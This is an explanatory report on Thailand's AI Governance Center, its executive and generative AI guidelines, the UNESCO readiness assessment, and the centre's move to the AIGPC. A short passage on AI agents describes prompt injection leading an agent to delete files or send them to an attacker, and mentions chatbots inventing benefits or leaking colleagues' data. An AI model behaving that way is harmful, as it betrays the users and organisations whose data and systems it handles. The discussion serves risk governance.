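# Thailand's AI Governance Center and its guidelines for organisations

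## What is the AI Governance Center, and what is it charged with?

The AI Governance Center (AIGC) is a Thai government unit that helps organisations use artificial intelligence responsibly. It is part of the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, and opened on 8 November 2022 as the AI Governance Clinic. "AI governance" here means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides where to use AI, who is responsible for the results and how much risk to accept. The centre writes guidelines, gives advice and trains managers and officials. Its two main guidelines, one for executives (2023) and one on generative AI (2024), are voluntary. In 2026 ETDA began turning the centre into an AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC).

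### ETDA and the national AI strategy

ETDA's general job is to make electronic transactions safe enough for people and firms to rely on. AI governance was one of four lines of work the agency planned for 2027, according to Spring News in *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026). The others were digital identity, help for smaller firms going digital, and supervision of online platforms.

The agency works under the *Electronic Transactions Development Agency Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)*. Its objectives under Section 4 are to promote electronic transactions and electronic commerce, and to promote standards and rules for digital technology so that systems connect securely. ETDA is legally neither a government department nor a state enterprise, but it is closely tied to the minister, who appoints the chair and six other members of its supervisory board. The ministry's permanent secretary, its top civil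 servant, also sits on the board. A companion law published in the Government Gazette on the same day, the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society's *Electronic Transactions Act (No. 3), B.E. 2562 (2019)*, added ETDA to the country's main statute on electronic transactions, which dates from 2001.

On 26 July 2022 the Cabinet approved the Thailand National AI Strategy and Action Plan 2022–2027, which the digital ministry had drawn up with the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) lists the plan's five strategies: social, ethical, legal and regulatory readiness; infrastructure; skills and education; technology and innovation; and the use of AI in the public and private sectors. The centre's work falls under the first. In the OECD's database of AI policies, Thailand's official contact point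 describes the centre as founded under the national strategy (*AI Governance Center*, 2025).

A strategy of this kind assigns work to the centre but does not by itself give it authority over anyone.

### The clinic of 2022

ETDA launched the Clinic less than four months after the Cabinet's decision. *Insights from Building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand*, a note from the Technical University of Munich, credits ETDA and a partner organisation, the Digital Asia Hub Thailand, with designing it alongside the university's Urs Gasser and Constanze Albrecht.

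At the launch event, ETDA signed a memorandum of understanding with the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research centre, and with the Ministry of Public Health's Department of Medical Services and Department of Health Service Support. The four bodies agreed to develop a governance framework for AI in medicine, share knowledge and educate the agencies concerned. According to NECTEC (2022), ETDA and NECTEC already had joint projects under the national plan, including a study of which AI standards Thailand needed and another of how to assess AI-based computer programs.

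ETDA based part of its case for the Clinic on the 2021 Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights and a Canadian research funder, which ranked Thailand 59th of 160 countries. Thailand's overall score of 52.63 was above the global average of 47.42, but its score for governance and ethics was below the average, as The Story Thailand reported in *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector* (2022). ETDA also argued that well-governed AI would raise confidence in electronic transactions and, in the long run, the confidence of foreign investors.

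The Clinic started with health, where hospital doctors had already begun to rely on AI for diagnosis, screening and treatment. The Government Public Relations Department's *AI Governance Clinic (AIGC)* gives the prevention of future harm from these uses as the reason. This also fitted the national strategy, whose first phase (2022–2023) covered government, agriculture and food, and medicine and health. ETDA does not seem to have cited that timetable as a reason, though it almost certainly knew about it. Despite its name, the Clinic's focus areas also included finance, business and education from the start.

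ETDA appears never to have announced when or why it changed "Clinic" to "Center", and the names overlapped. OpenGov Asia's *Thailand Transforming Governance with AI*, an early news item on a meeting about the draft framework, has "AI Governance Clinic by ETDA (AIGC Centre)" in its opening sentence. TUM still used "Clinic" when the EU's AI Act was close to adoption, probably in late 2023 or early 2024. ETDA used "AI Governance Center" in a notice about an agreement it signed with a South Korean AI agency at a conference in Gwangju in 2024. The new name therefore probably came into regular use around 2023 or 2024. The abbreviation stayed the same because both words begin with C. The reason for the change is a guess, but "Center" may have better suited a standing office with publications and a roster of experts.

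### Four missions

Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, presented the centre's four missions at the launch, and ETDA still listed them on the centre's web page in early 2026. The first is to develop an AI governance framework that suits Thailand and agrees with international policy. The second is to advise on AI policy and governance. The third is to produce and share information and research on well-governed uses of AI. The fourth is to build a network of Thai and foreign experts who exchange research and technical knowledge.

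Only the first two of the centre's four missions, the framework and the advice, are limited to "electronic transactions". ETDA's summary of the centre uses the same phrase and adds that the framework is for electronic transactions in every sector.

The agency's legal remit explains the phrase. Sections 4 and 5 of ETDA's founding Act, which set out its objectives and duties, do not mention artificial intelligence, but they let the agency recommend standards for electronic transactions, provide academic services and knowledge about them, train its own staff and outsiders, and make agreements with Thai and foreign bodies. Each of the four missions fairly closely matches something on that list, provided the AI relates to electronic transactions. The objective of promoting standards for "digital technology" gives ETDA a second, broader legal basis, although its aim is still for systems to connect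 securely.

The qualifier may not limit the centre much in practice. Medicine was the first field the centre entered, although an algorithm that reads a scan for signs of disease is not an electronic transaction in any everyday sense. The qualifier hardly matters when the centre gives advice, since nobody has to take it. It would matter more if ETDA tried to impose duties on hospitals or schools, because ETDA would then need a legal basis that clearly covered them. The qualifier may also be being dropped. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) uses the centre's new name and lists its four missions as guidelines and tools, monitoring of AI risks and laws, training, and advice, with no mention of electronic transactions.

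### Who does the work

The centre has a small formal structure and relies heavily on people who have other jobs. ETDA's staff run it, and the agency's training arm, the Academy of Digital Transformation, works with it on courses. The centre also has two groups of outsiders, whom ETDA lists by name.

The International Policy Advisory Panel has nine members and makes recommendations to the centre on governance, publications, training and international contacts. Seven hold posts abroad, including Gasser; Kerstin Vokinger, a professor of law and medicine in Zurich; and Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of the Governance Lab at New York University. The two Thai members are Nawanan Theera-Ampornpunt, a physician who also works on personal data protection, and Rom Hiranpruk, who sits on the supervisory board of the national cybersecurity agency. Gasser also led the draft-framework meeting that OpenGov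 Asia covered. He and Vokinger taught Thai regulators, hospital leaders and physicians on a course that the Clinic co-hosted, according to TUM's *Prof. Urs Gasser takes part in the AI Executive Program*.

The second group is the 21 expert fellows. They write policy and technical research, develop courses and provide the consultation service, so much of what an organisation receives from the centre may come from them. Ten hold posts at Thai universities. The rest include a lawyer from the Administrative Court Office, a medical AI researcher at Siriraj hospital in Bangkok, a researcher from NECTEC and an AI specialist from Kasikornbank's technology group. Sak is also a fellow, so the staff and fellows overlap.

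This arrangement gives a modest office access to expertise in law, medicine and engineering that it could not easily hire. It also carries an obvious risk of conflicts of interest, since at least three fellows founded or co-founded AI companies and may also advise organisations on how to govern AI. That need not be improper, and people who build AI systems have knowledge that lawyers lack. But ETDA's list does not explain how the agency handles such conflicts.

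ETDA's public description of the centre includes no budget or staff number. Under ETDA's Act, the agency as a whole is funded by an annual government grant, fees and service charges, and donations, including foreign ones. The agency keeps its income instead of passing it to the Ministry of Finance, and its board approves the yearly budget. None of this shows what share goes to AI governance, so there is no way to judge whether the centre's resources match its four missions.

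### The other Thai AI bodies

The Prime Minister chairs the National AI Committee, the top body in Thai AI policy. It brings together more than 40 public bodies, companies and experts, with the permanent secretaries of the digital and higher education ministries as its secretaries. The committee leads the national strategy, monitors progress and coordinates the agencies. The AI Governance Center works several levels below it. UNESCO found that private firms had too little weight on the committee and that the strategy's annual report listed achievements without analysing what had gone wrong.

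Different agencies write guidance for different audiences. The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), a sister body in the digital ministry, wrote the Thailand Artificial Intelligence Ethics Guideline, which users can apply to judge how well they comply with AI ethics. The National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA), NECTEC's parent, wrote a guideline for academics and researchers. ETDA's two guidelines are for people who run organisations. Sak has placed them on a third tier of AI governance, which is putting it into practice inside companies. He told the Bangkok Post that ETDA planned up to 50 guidelines, tools and checklists at that level, on subjects such as buying AI and redesigning jobs.

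A university hospital that runs AI research and also treats patients could reasonably use all three sets of guidance, even though the division is clear on paper. UNESCO judged that implementation across the country "remains fragmented" and that the institutions' capacity to oversee AI was still at an early stage.

The first attempts at AI legislation came from the same two offices of the digital ministry. ONDE drafted a decree regulating businesses that use AI, with obligations that depended on risk, as in the EU's AI Act. ETDA, which houses the centre, drafted a law to promote AI innovation through test environments, data sharing, standards and risk assessment, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins.

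### What the centre can and cannot do

ETDA has some regulatory powers. Its chief executive at the time, Surangkana Wayuparb, presented the 2019 reform as a move into regulation, in The Nation's *ETDA embraces regulator role*. Section 5(6) of ETDA's Act lets the agency supervise businesses that provide services relating to electronic transactions, where a royal decree under the electronic transactions law covers them. Online platforms are the clearest case. Under the decree on digital platforms, they must disclose the main parameters of their algorithms, so ETDA does regulate some uses of AI. But a hospital does not become such a business by buying a diagnostic tool, nor does a factory by screening job applicants with a chatbot.

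It is less clear whether certification is part of the centre's role. Section 5(7) lets the agency certify conformity with standards for the use of electronic transactions, which could conceivably include an AI standard. However, UNESCO found no established framework in Thailand for testing, auditing or certifying AI systems. The centre has a test environment for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but the *AI Governance Center* entry describes its testing tools as benefiting businesses and researchers and doesn't suggest that anyone must use them.

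The centre therefore has no general power to inspect or license an organisation's AI, or to fine anyone over it. It can recommend, teach, advise and, by agreement, test. According to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*, ETDA's executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, was still describing the centre's guidance as voluntary in June 2026, pending approval of a plan to bind state agencies to it. A company that ignores both guidelines faces no penalty from the centre, though it may have to answer to the Personal Data Protection Committee if it mishandles personal data. Tilleke & Gibbins describe one version of the draft AI law that would put the centre in charge of overseeing it, but in November 2026 ETDA was still working to get a law passed.

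## What do the two guidelines ask organisations to do?

The executive guideline (2023) covers how managers should organise, plan and control the use of AI in general. The generative AI guideline (2024) adds advice on AI that produces text, images, code and other content. Both build on the national AI ethics guideline, which the Cabinet approved in 2021. Few organisations had put it into practice, according to the OECD's *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), so ETDA wrote more practical guidance for leaders.

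The ethics guideline has six principles: competitiveness and sustainable development; respect for laws, ethics and international standards; transparency and accountability; security and privacy; fairness; and reliability. The English slide version of the executive guideline, ETDA's *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive*, gives managers four aims that are more concrete. The AI should meet the organisation's business objectives, follow the ethics principles and comply with the law, and its risks should stay within the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept.

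### Structure, strategy and operation

The executive guideline has three parts. The first, on structure, starts with an AI governance council, which has three jobs:

- **Direction:** it sets the AI strategy, policies and procedures.
- **Monitoring:** it checks how well the AI performs and whether its use stays within the policies, the law and the risk appetite.
- **Evaluation:** it judges whether the AI achieved its purpose and whether the governance arrangements themselves work, then tells staff and others affected what will improve.

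At a minimum, the council needs an executive senior enough to make decisions and commit resources, plus people from the legal or compliance, business and technical teams. It can bring in regulators or subject experts if necessary. ETDA suggests that an existing ethics board or governance, risk and compliance team could take on the work.

Below the council, the guideline divides responsibilities between two levels. People at the strategic level approve goals and policies, decide where to use AI and oversee risk. People at the implementation level prepare data, build and test models, put them into use and keep them secure. Both groups need training, and ETDA suggests subjects in business, technology and compliance, such as managing AI projects, deep learning and the law.

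The strategy part has four steps. Managers find areas where AI could add value, rank possible uses by importance and readiness, develop a data strategy to support them, and draw up a roadmap and prototypes. They also assess what could go wrong for individuals, the organisation and society. ETDA's examples are cyberattacks, privacy violations, unfairness, poor data, rule breaches and loss of trust. For methods of assessing these risks, ETDA refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 23894:2023 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

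The operation part covers an AI system from design through data preparation, model building, deployment, monitoring and evaluation to retirement, with the council overseeing every stage. Under this part, the organisation should also tell users when they are dealing with AI, explain what the system can and cannot do and what its decisions may lead to, and give them a way to report problems. If it allows users to turn the AI off, it should explain how.

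The guideline comes with three toolkits: an AI Readiness Assessment, an AI Use Case Canvas for planning a particular use, and a Risk Assessment. The *AI Governance Center* entry also mentions an AI Readiness Scan (AIRS) and AI Risk Assessment tools, which are probably later versions of the readiness and risk toolkits.

### How much human control?

The most detailed advice in the strategy part is about how involved people should stay in what an AI system does. ETDA distinguishes three levels of involvement.

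| Level | Who is in control | ETDA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People control all operations and make all decisions; the AI only offers information or recommendations | AI helps a doctor to diagnose disease |
| Human-over-the-loop | The AI works or decides automatically, but people can intervene or stop it | A computer-vision system inspects products, and staff can pause it if it makes errors |
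| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI works or decides automatically, and people cannot intervene or stop it | A chatbot, or a system that recommends products from customers' behaviour |

An organisation can choose by considering the level of risk, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could remedy it, and whether human intervention is feasible.

The chatbot doesn't fit the definition of "out of the loop" well, because a company can switch off its customer chatbot, and the operation part of the same guideline expects organisations to monitor their AI and retire it. The label makes more sense for a single reply, which the customer usually reads before any employee could correct it. ETDA does not specify whether an organisation should classify individual replies, which are out of the loop, or the chatbot service as a whole, which is over the loop.

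The four factors are more useful than the label, but they can conflict. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends shoes. The risk is low, a bad suggestion does little harm, the customer can return the shoes, and it would be impractical to pay someone to read every message first. All four factors favour letting the chatbot answer without human control. Now suppose a hospital's chatbot answers questions about medicines. A wrong dose could do severe and permanent harm, yet reading every reply in advance is just as impractical. Three factors favour human control, the fourth counts against it, and ETDA gives no rule for settling the conflict.

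The hospital would probably do best to redesign the chatbot so that it handles opening hours and passes questions about medicines to a pharmacist. Managers can arrive at this design by using the four factors to classify each task separately. They are less likely to do that if they stop reading when they see "chatbot" in the out-of-the-loop column.

### What the generative AI guideline adds

A six-person team at the centre, including Sak, wrote the *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations*, which ETDA published in October 2024. It keeps the three-part structure and applies it to generative AI, which creates new material resembling its training data in response to a written instruction, or prompt, whereas older systems mostly predict, decide or recommend.

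The guideline describes eight limitations of the technology, each with a short example. In one, an AI system recommends shares in a company that does not exist. In another, a teacher uses AI to mark essays and cannot explain why a pupil got a particular mark. These examples may be more useful to a busy executive than the formal list of risks that follows.

That list has twelve risks, which ETDA took from a NIST document on generative AI. Six of them concern harmful content:

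- information that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- "confabulation", or plausible answers that are false
- advice or images that encourage violence
- obscene or abusive material
- toxic or biased material
- false or distorted information that people spread, damaging trust

Another three are data privacy, information security and intellectual property. The remaining three are the environmental cost of training models, a poor division of work between people and AI (such as staff accepting its answers without checking them), and unvetted material from outside suppliers. In a small slip, the Thai wording of the first item omits biological weapons, although the English label beside it includes them.

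ETDA's reference list cites NIST's draft of April 2024. NIST published the final version that July, about three months before the Thai guideline came out. The final version still has twelve risks, with some changes of name and content, so an organisation that works from the Thai list misses little. For example, NIST moved hateful content from the category on bias to the one on violent material.

A bigger difficulty is that NIST's list covers dangers to society as well as to the organisation using the AI. For example, few companies that use AI for marketing need to consider whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. ETDA leaves each organisation to judge how likely and how damaging each risk is, which is sensible, but a small firm may not know where to start.

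The guideline then suggests nine ways of managing the risks. An organisation should:

1. set up a governance structure with clear responsibilities
2. check regularly that its use of AI complies with laws and rules
3. encourage ethical use through training and checks
4. keep people involved in work done with AI
5. get different departments to work together
6. govern the data that it uses with AI
7. monitor, evaluate and improve the system, before and after launch
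8. vet products and services from outside suppliers
9. protect its systems against cyberattack

ETDA presents these as examples, so organisations can add others.

### Adopters, customizers and makers

How much of this an organisation can do depends partly on how it gets its AI. The guideline describes three kinds of user, in order of technical complexity.

An adopter uses an off-the-shelf product, as when a marketing team writes copy with Microsoft 365 Copilot. A customizer adapts an existing model, in one of two main ways. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant passages in the organisation's documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. With fine-tuning, developers train the model further on specialised data. ETDA's example of a customizer is a customer service department whose chatbot uses RAG to draw on product information and common questions.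 A maker trains a new model from scratch. For example, an asset management company might train one to be good at both finance and Thai. An organisation can use more than one approach.

Complexity is a poor guide to risk, though. A clinic that pastes patients' notes into an off-the-shelf chatbot is only an adopter, but it may be taking a bigger risk than a company that trains its own model to describe furniture. ETDA also doesn't match the nine measures to the three kinds of user. Much of the guideline's advice on operation, such as preparing data for model development and building in safeguards, suits customizers and makers. Most Thai organisations that use generative AI are probably adopters, which usually can't change the model and so depend more on choosing a good supplier and checking the results.

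### The HR chatbot

The guideline uses a hypothetical case to show how risks and measures relate. An organisation sets up a chatbot to answer employees' questions about benefits, pay and performance reviews. The chatbot saves the human resources (HR) department work, but some employees report that it gives wrong answers and reveals confidential information.

One fault is confabulation, in which the chatbot describes benefits that do not appear in the organisation's documents. The matching measure is to monitor, evaluate and improve the system. The organisation adds a button for employees to mark an answer as right or wrong, looks for the cause of the bad answers and corrects it, for example by using RAG so that the chatbot draws on the actual benefits documents.

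The chatbot's other fault is using one employee's personal data to answer another's question. This is a data privacy risk, and the matching measure is better data governance. The organisation should set rules on who can see sensitive data and decide clearly which data it will use with the AI.

Both pairings are reasonable, but RAG could fix the invented benefits while making the leak worse. If the chatbot can search a folder of performance reviews without checking who is asking, it will retrieve the wrong person's review more easily than before. The organisation would have to apply its access rules to every search, so that the chatbot can find only documents the employee asking is allowed to read. This is the hardest part, and ETDA recommends access controls without explaining it.

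The feedback button also helps much more with invented allowances than with leaked performance reviews. An employee told about a non-existent allowance may well find out and complain, but someone who sees a colleague's review may say nothing, and the colleague may never know. Testing before launch would be a better defence. The guideline recommends such testing elsewhere but not in this example, which also doesn't advise suspending the chatbot or telling the employee whose data it disclosed.

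In a second example, a bank uses AI to write credit card advertising. The example adds the risks of copyright infringement and misleading offers, and the bank's marketing staff check the text before it reaches customers. The two examples discuss only four of the twelve risks, so organisations have little more than a description of the other eight.

### Can an organisation show that it complies?

The 2024 *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* states that ignoring it, or following only parts of it, breaks no law. This disclaimer covers only the guideline, so data protection law still applies. The OECD lists the executive guideline as non-binding, though ETDA has proposed making its guidance mandatory for state agencies.

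ETDA also calls the 2024 advice a broad framework that each organisation has to supplement with its own analysis. That seems reasonable for a voluntary text that has to suit both banks and ministries, but it makes it harder to tell whether an organisation has followed the advice.

Some points are easy to check, such as whether a council exists or whether users can report errors. The central instruction in both guidelines, to keep risk within the organisation's risk appetite, is hard to check. Each organisation sets its own risk appetite, so one that will tolerate almost any risk can comply without changing much. Neither guideline gives a threshold, such as a maximum error rate for a chatbot, or a procedure for an auditor to decide whether an organisation has passed or failed.

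The toolkits may fill some of this gap, since readiness and risk assessments normally take managers through set questions and may produce a score. But an organisation that assesses itself still has no outside check on its answers. ETDA seems to have recognised that more was needed. The audit firm BABL AI reported in a September 2025 update to *Thailand Unveils New Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI in Organizations* that ETDA planned a compliance toolkit and self-assessment checklists by the end of that year. Organisations would use them to show that they followed the guidance, through risk registers, impact assessments and criteria for human involvement.

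That plan may have become the Thai AI EIA Playbook, which ETDA adapted from UNESCO's method for ethical impact assessment (EIA). The event notice *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* (2026) gave 30 June 2026 as the launch date for a playbook and toolkits of this kind. A press release after the event, *ถอดบทเรียน “AIGW 2026”* (2026), lists the steps. An organisation sets its goal, identifies the people affected, assesses the risks, puts measures in place before use, decides who is responsible and follows up once the system is running.

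This gives an outsider more to check than either guideline does, because each step should leave a record. However, the press release mentions no minimum standard and no independent auditor. Sectoral regulators are also writing their own AI guidance, some of it more specific. SEC Thailand's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026), for the capital market, includes sample criteria for scoring risks.

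There is also little evidence that the recommended measures work. Of the 16 items in the 2024 guideline's reference list, 12 come from consultancies, research firms and technology companies, including McKinsey, Microsoft and Google. These are reasonable sources on how the technology works and what companies do with it, but weaker support for claims that a particular control prevents leaks or errors. The guideline offers no results from Thai organisations that have tried its advice.

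### Later editions and AI agents

ETDA does not appear to have issued a new edition of either guideline, although it has simplified its generative AI guidance for schools. The OECD entry, updated in December 2025, still lists the 2023 executive guideline as active and lists no successor. Much of the advice still applies, since a council, a risk assessment and a feedback channel do not depend on which model an organisation uses.

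AI agents are a harder case because they carry out a series of steps for their users, such as searching files, sending messages and changing records, with less human review of each step than the chatbots in the guidelines. ETDA appears to have published no guidance for organisations on using agents.

The 2024 guideline relies heavily on users checking an AI system's output before they act on it, but an agent may act before anyone checks. If an HR chatbot invents an allowance, the employee it misleads can still ask a colleague, whereas an HR agent with access to the payroll might pay the allowance. The ability to act also increases security risks. The guideline warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the AI instructions that make it misbehave. This may cause a chatbot to give a bad answer or reveal data, while an agent could also delete files or send them to the attacker.

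ETDA's three levels of human involvement could still help with agents. An organisation might let an agent sort documents while staff supervise, but require a person to approve every payment. However, being able to stop an agent is much less useful if it finishes the job before anyone notices a mistake. Neither guideline covers how to limit an agent's access or which of its actions should wait for approval.

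Singapore has moved faster than Thailand on guidance for AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a voluntary framework in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, and published version 1.5, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May. In Thailand, draft guidelines for financial service providers already cover AI agents, according to Mondaq's *Thailand Drafts AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers*. Thai financial firms may therefore get official advice on agents before ETDA writes any for organisations in general.

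## What part did ETDA play in UNESCO's assessment of Thailand, and what followed?

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its assessment of Thailand's readiness for ethical AI in 2025. NECTEC led the work in Thailand. ETDA ran a separate project alongside it, and the assessment covered ETDA's guidelines. UNESCO recommended a national AI governance centre that would draw on ETDA's expertise. ETDA is now turning its own centre into a similar body, although the idea predates the recommendation.

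### How the assessment worked

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It is a non-binding text that starts from human rights, human dignity and the environment, and suggests policies to governments. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) helps a government find the gaps in its laws, institutions and data that would stop it from following the Recommendation. UNESCO then uses the results to decide what support to offer. The method has five dimensions:

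- legal and regulatory, such as data protection and public procurement
- social and cultural, such as inclusion and public trust
- scientific and educational, such as research and AI courses
- economic, such as jobs and investment
- technical and infrastructural, such as computing power and standards

The Thai assessment began with a launch event on 4 December 2024. The team collected information through surveys and interviews with more than 30 institutions, then presented early findings at two meetings. The first, on 19 February 2025, drew 114 people and dealt with law, the economy and infrastructure. The second, on 14 March, drew 89 people and covered law again, along with society, science and education. Over 100 people came to a workshop on 6 May to check the findings and recommendations. The European Union funded the project.

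UNESCO lists civil society among the participants, but its descriptions of who attended these four events mention only officials, diplomats, companies, academics and international organisations. Campaigners and community groups may therefore have had less influence on the results.

### Who did what

NECTEC and its parent, NSTDA, gathered data, gave technical input and coordinated the agencies on behalf of the higher education ministry. The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy research institute, worked on consultation, policy analysis and the recommendations. Bodies under one of the two ministries behind the national AI strategy were therefore leading an assessment of the strategy's progress. The report still includes criticism of the strategy, so the arrangement doesn't seem to have stopped them from criticising it.

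In its acknowledgements, UNESCO credits ETDA and ONDE, ETDA's sister body in the digital ministry, with "pivotal roles" in Thailand's progress on AI in general, rather than in the assessment specifically. ETDA very likely supplied information for the assessment, since the report covers its guidelines and projects.

ETDA's own project, "Operationalizing the Framework of UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI", was meant to work out how to address the gaps identified in the assessment. ETDA was to develop concrete plans for the Recommendation's 11 policy areas, which include data, health, education, gender and the environment. UNESCO expected three results: a national implementation plan, better public understanding of AI, and a dashboard or similar tool to track progress. ETDA would base the national plan on the assessment's findings.

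ETDA does not appear to have published either the plan or the dashboard. Thailand's National Security Council promised in a notice, *The 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025*, that Thailand would show a "Monitoring Dashboard of Thailand" at that event in June 2025. At the forum, the prime minister announced a tool that would track how UNESCO's member states were applying the Recommendation, which sounds like a bigger project that was still in development. ETDA may have shown a prototype to delegates or kept a working version for officials, but neither would let the public check Thailand's progress.

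The Thai AI EIA Playbook of 2026 is the closest thing to a published result, since ethical impact assessment is one of the 11 policy areas. The playbook helps an organisation assess a particular use of AI, whereas the plan was supposed to set out what the country would do.

### What UNESCO found

UNESCO concluded overall that Thailand had principles and guidelines but lacked the means to apply them consistently. The country had no AI-specific law, implementation was fragmented, and its oversight capacity was "nascent".

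ETDA's guidance cannot fill some of the legal gaps. The Personal Data Protection Act gives people no explicit right to object to automated decisions, and public bodies had no duty to tell people when they used AI to make such decisions. ETDA's executive guideline advises organisations to tell users when they are dealing with AI, but it is voluntary, so someone who loses a benefit because of an undisclosed AI system cannot enforce it.

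Public procurement had a similar weakness, as Thailand had no guidelines for judging the risks to human rights when an agency buys AI. A special committee must approve government computer projects above 100 million baht, but it considers only technical feasibility and financial efficiency. Procurement officials may not have known what to ask either, since the state's digital government academy offered its courses only to IT staff and did not cover AI governance or ethics.

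Thailand has no established framework for testing or auditing AI, which matters to ETDA's centre because its tools rely mostly on organisations assessing themselves. UNESCO wanted Thailand to accredit laboratories that could test AI for fairness, explainability and robustness. It also wanted facilities that imitate real conditions, and checks on systems after release. Without these, a hospital that follows ETDA's advice carefully will struggle to get independent confirmation that its AI is safe.

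UNESCO reported that 18 percent of Thai firms were using AI and another 74 percent were preparing to. This was good timing for an advisory body like the centre, because most of the businesses it might advise had not yet started using AI.

A year later the digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, gave a much more flattering picture. According to the ministry's press release, *ดีอี–ETDA เปิดสัปดาห์ AIGW 2026* (2026), he cited rankings that put Thailand second in the world for social acceptance of AI and 11th for the effectiveness of its AI governance. These rankings don't necessarily contradict UNESCO, because they compare countries with one another, and Thailand could rank well and still have no established way to audit an AI system.

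### Recommendation 2.3

In recommendation 2.3, UNESCO advised Thailand to "explore the establishment of a dedicated AI Governance and Policy Center" that would use ETDA's expertise. Over time, the centre could become a UNESCO Category 2 Centre, a status for institutions that work with UNESCO without being part of it. It would serve Southeast Asia as a hub for policy development, training and putting ethical principles into practice. It could also work with UNESCO's Global Observatory on the Ethics of AI.

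The wording is a little odd because ETDA had been running an AI Governance Center since 2022, as the same report notes. UNESCO could have meant a new institution or a bigger role for the existing one. The report's executive summary refers to a "National AI Governance Center" that would improve coordination, along with working groups from different sectors. Neither passage mentions powers to inspect or punish anyone.

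UNESCO rated the recommendation high priority, for 2025–2026, but at least 13 of the report's 22 recommendations have the same rating. The low-priority ones include a right to object to automated decisions and guidelines for buying AI, both with a timeline running to 2030. Changing the data protection law may take longer than setting up a centre. But the centre can only advise a bank on its lending software, and a customer whom the software turns down needs a right to challenge the decision.

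ETDA was planning its new centre before this recommendation. The Bangkok Post's *Thailand in drive to promote AI ethics* (2024) reports that ETDA's adviser Sak Segkhoonthod was already talking about setting up an AI training centre with UNESCO for developing countries in the region. The recommendation may have given that plan UNESCO's support and a possible legal form. It may also have partly reflected what Thai officials already wanted. No public account of the decision seems to establish how much difference the report made.

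### From AIGC to AIGPC

Thailand presented the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC) at UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. On the first day, Prasert Jantararuangtong, then digital minister, formally proposed a regional centre with that name (The Reporter Asia, *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum*, 2025). Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra announced it in her speech the next day (The Nation, *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum*, 2025). ETDA called this the "official launch" in its news release (*H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI*, 2025).

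"Launch" was probably too strong a word. The National Security Council had promised a launch in the English text of its notice, but in the Thai text it promised only to show the direction of the push for such a centre. The Thai text proved more accurate. A year later, on 22 June 2026, ETDA was still describing the change as yet to come, and was restructuring the centre's mission and operations to suit its regional role, according to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026). A week later, ETDA's executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, announced that the AIGC "will transition" to the AIGPC, in GovInsider's words.

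Accounts of what happened next differ. Tanaset (2026), in *Governance Meets Reality*, wrote that the centre "formally became" the AIGPC in late June. Tanaset works for a Thai state office on research policy and should be well informed, but the same article dates the start of the centre's work to 2025, three years too late. On 3 July, ETDA was still co-hosting an event through its "AI Governance Center (AIGC)", according to Thairath (2026). Later that month, Chaichanok told a United Nations meeting in Geneva about "the establishment of" the AIGPC, according to a summary by Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). By November, Post Today was describing the AIGPC as a body that ETDA had set up.

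The new name therefore seems to have replaced the old one during the second half of 2026, but ETDA does not appear to have announced that the restructuring behind it is complete. There is also no sign that the AIGPC has become a separate legal body. It remains part of ETDA, with ETDA's powers.

### What the new body does differently

ETDA's slogan for the change is "Practice over Policy". The AIGPC is supposed to help organisations at each stage, from checking whether they are ready for AI to monitoring a system after launch. ETDA's July 2026 press release, *ถอดบทเรียน “AIGW 2026”*, lists playbooks, assessment tools, pilot projects, workshops and a network of experts.

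Much of this is not new, since the old centre already had assessment tools, courses and outside experts. The pilot projects are a clearer change, because they could show whether the advice works in a real organisation. ETDA also plans a governance sandbox, according to Post Today. Sandboxes usually let organisations try things under supervision before using them more widely.

The AIGPC's regional role is newer. ETDA wants the center to help other countries adapt AI governance to their own laws and circumstances instead of copying one country's model. An early example is a master class planned for 2026 in Bangkok, with participants from ten countries. Such courses are useful, but the AIGPC would have to do much more to become the place that governments in the region turn to for help.

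In its 2025 release from the Bangkok forum, ETDA said the AIGPC would offer "certification programs" as well as training and research, but its June 2026 description of the centre's work omits certification. ETDA may have meant only certificates for people who finish a course. If it meant certifying AI systems, that would have addressed one of the gaps UNESCO identified, and it would have needed the testing standards and laboratories that Thailand lacked.

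### Has UNESCO granted Category 2 status?

No. ETDA describes the status as a long-term goal and expects the process to continue until early 2028.

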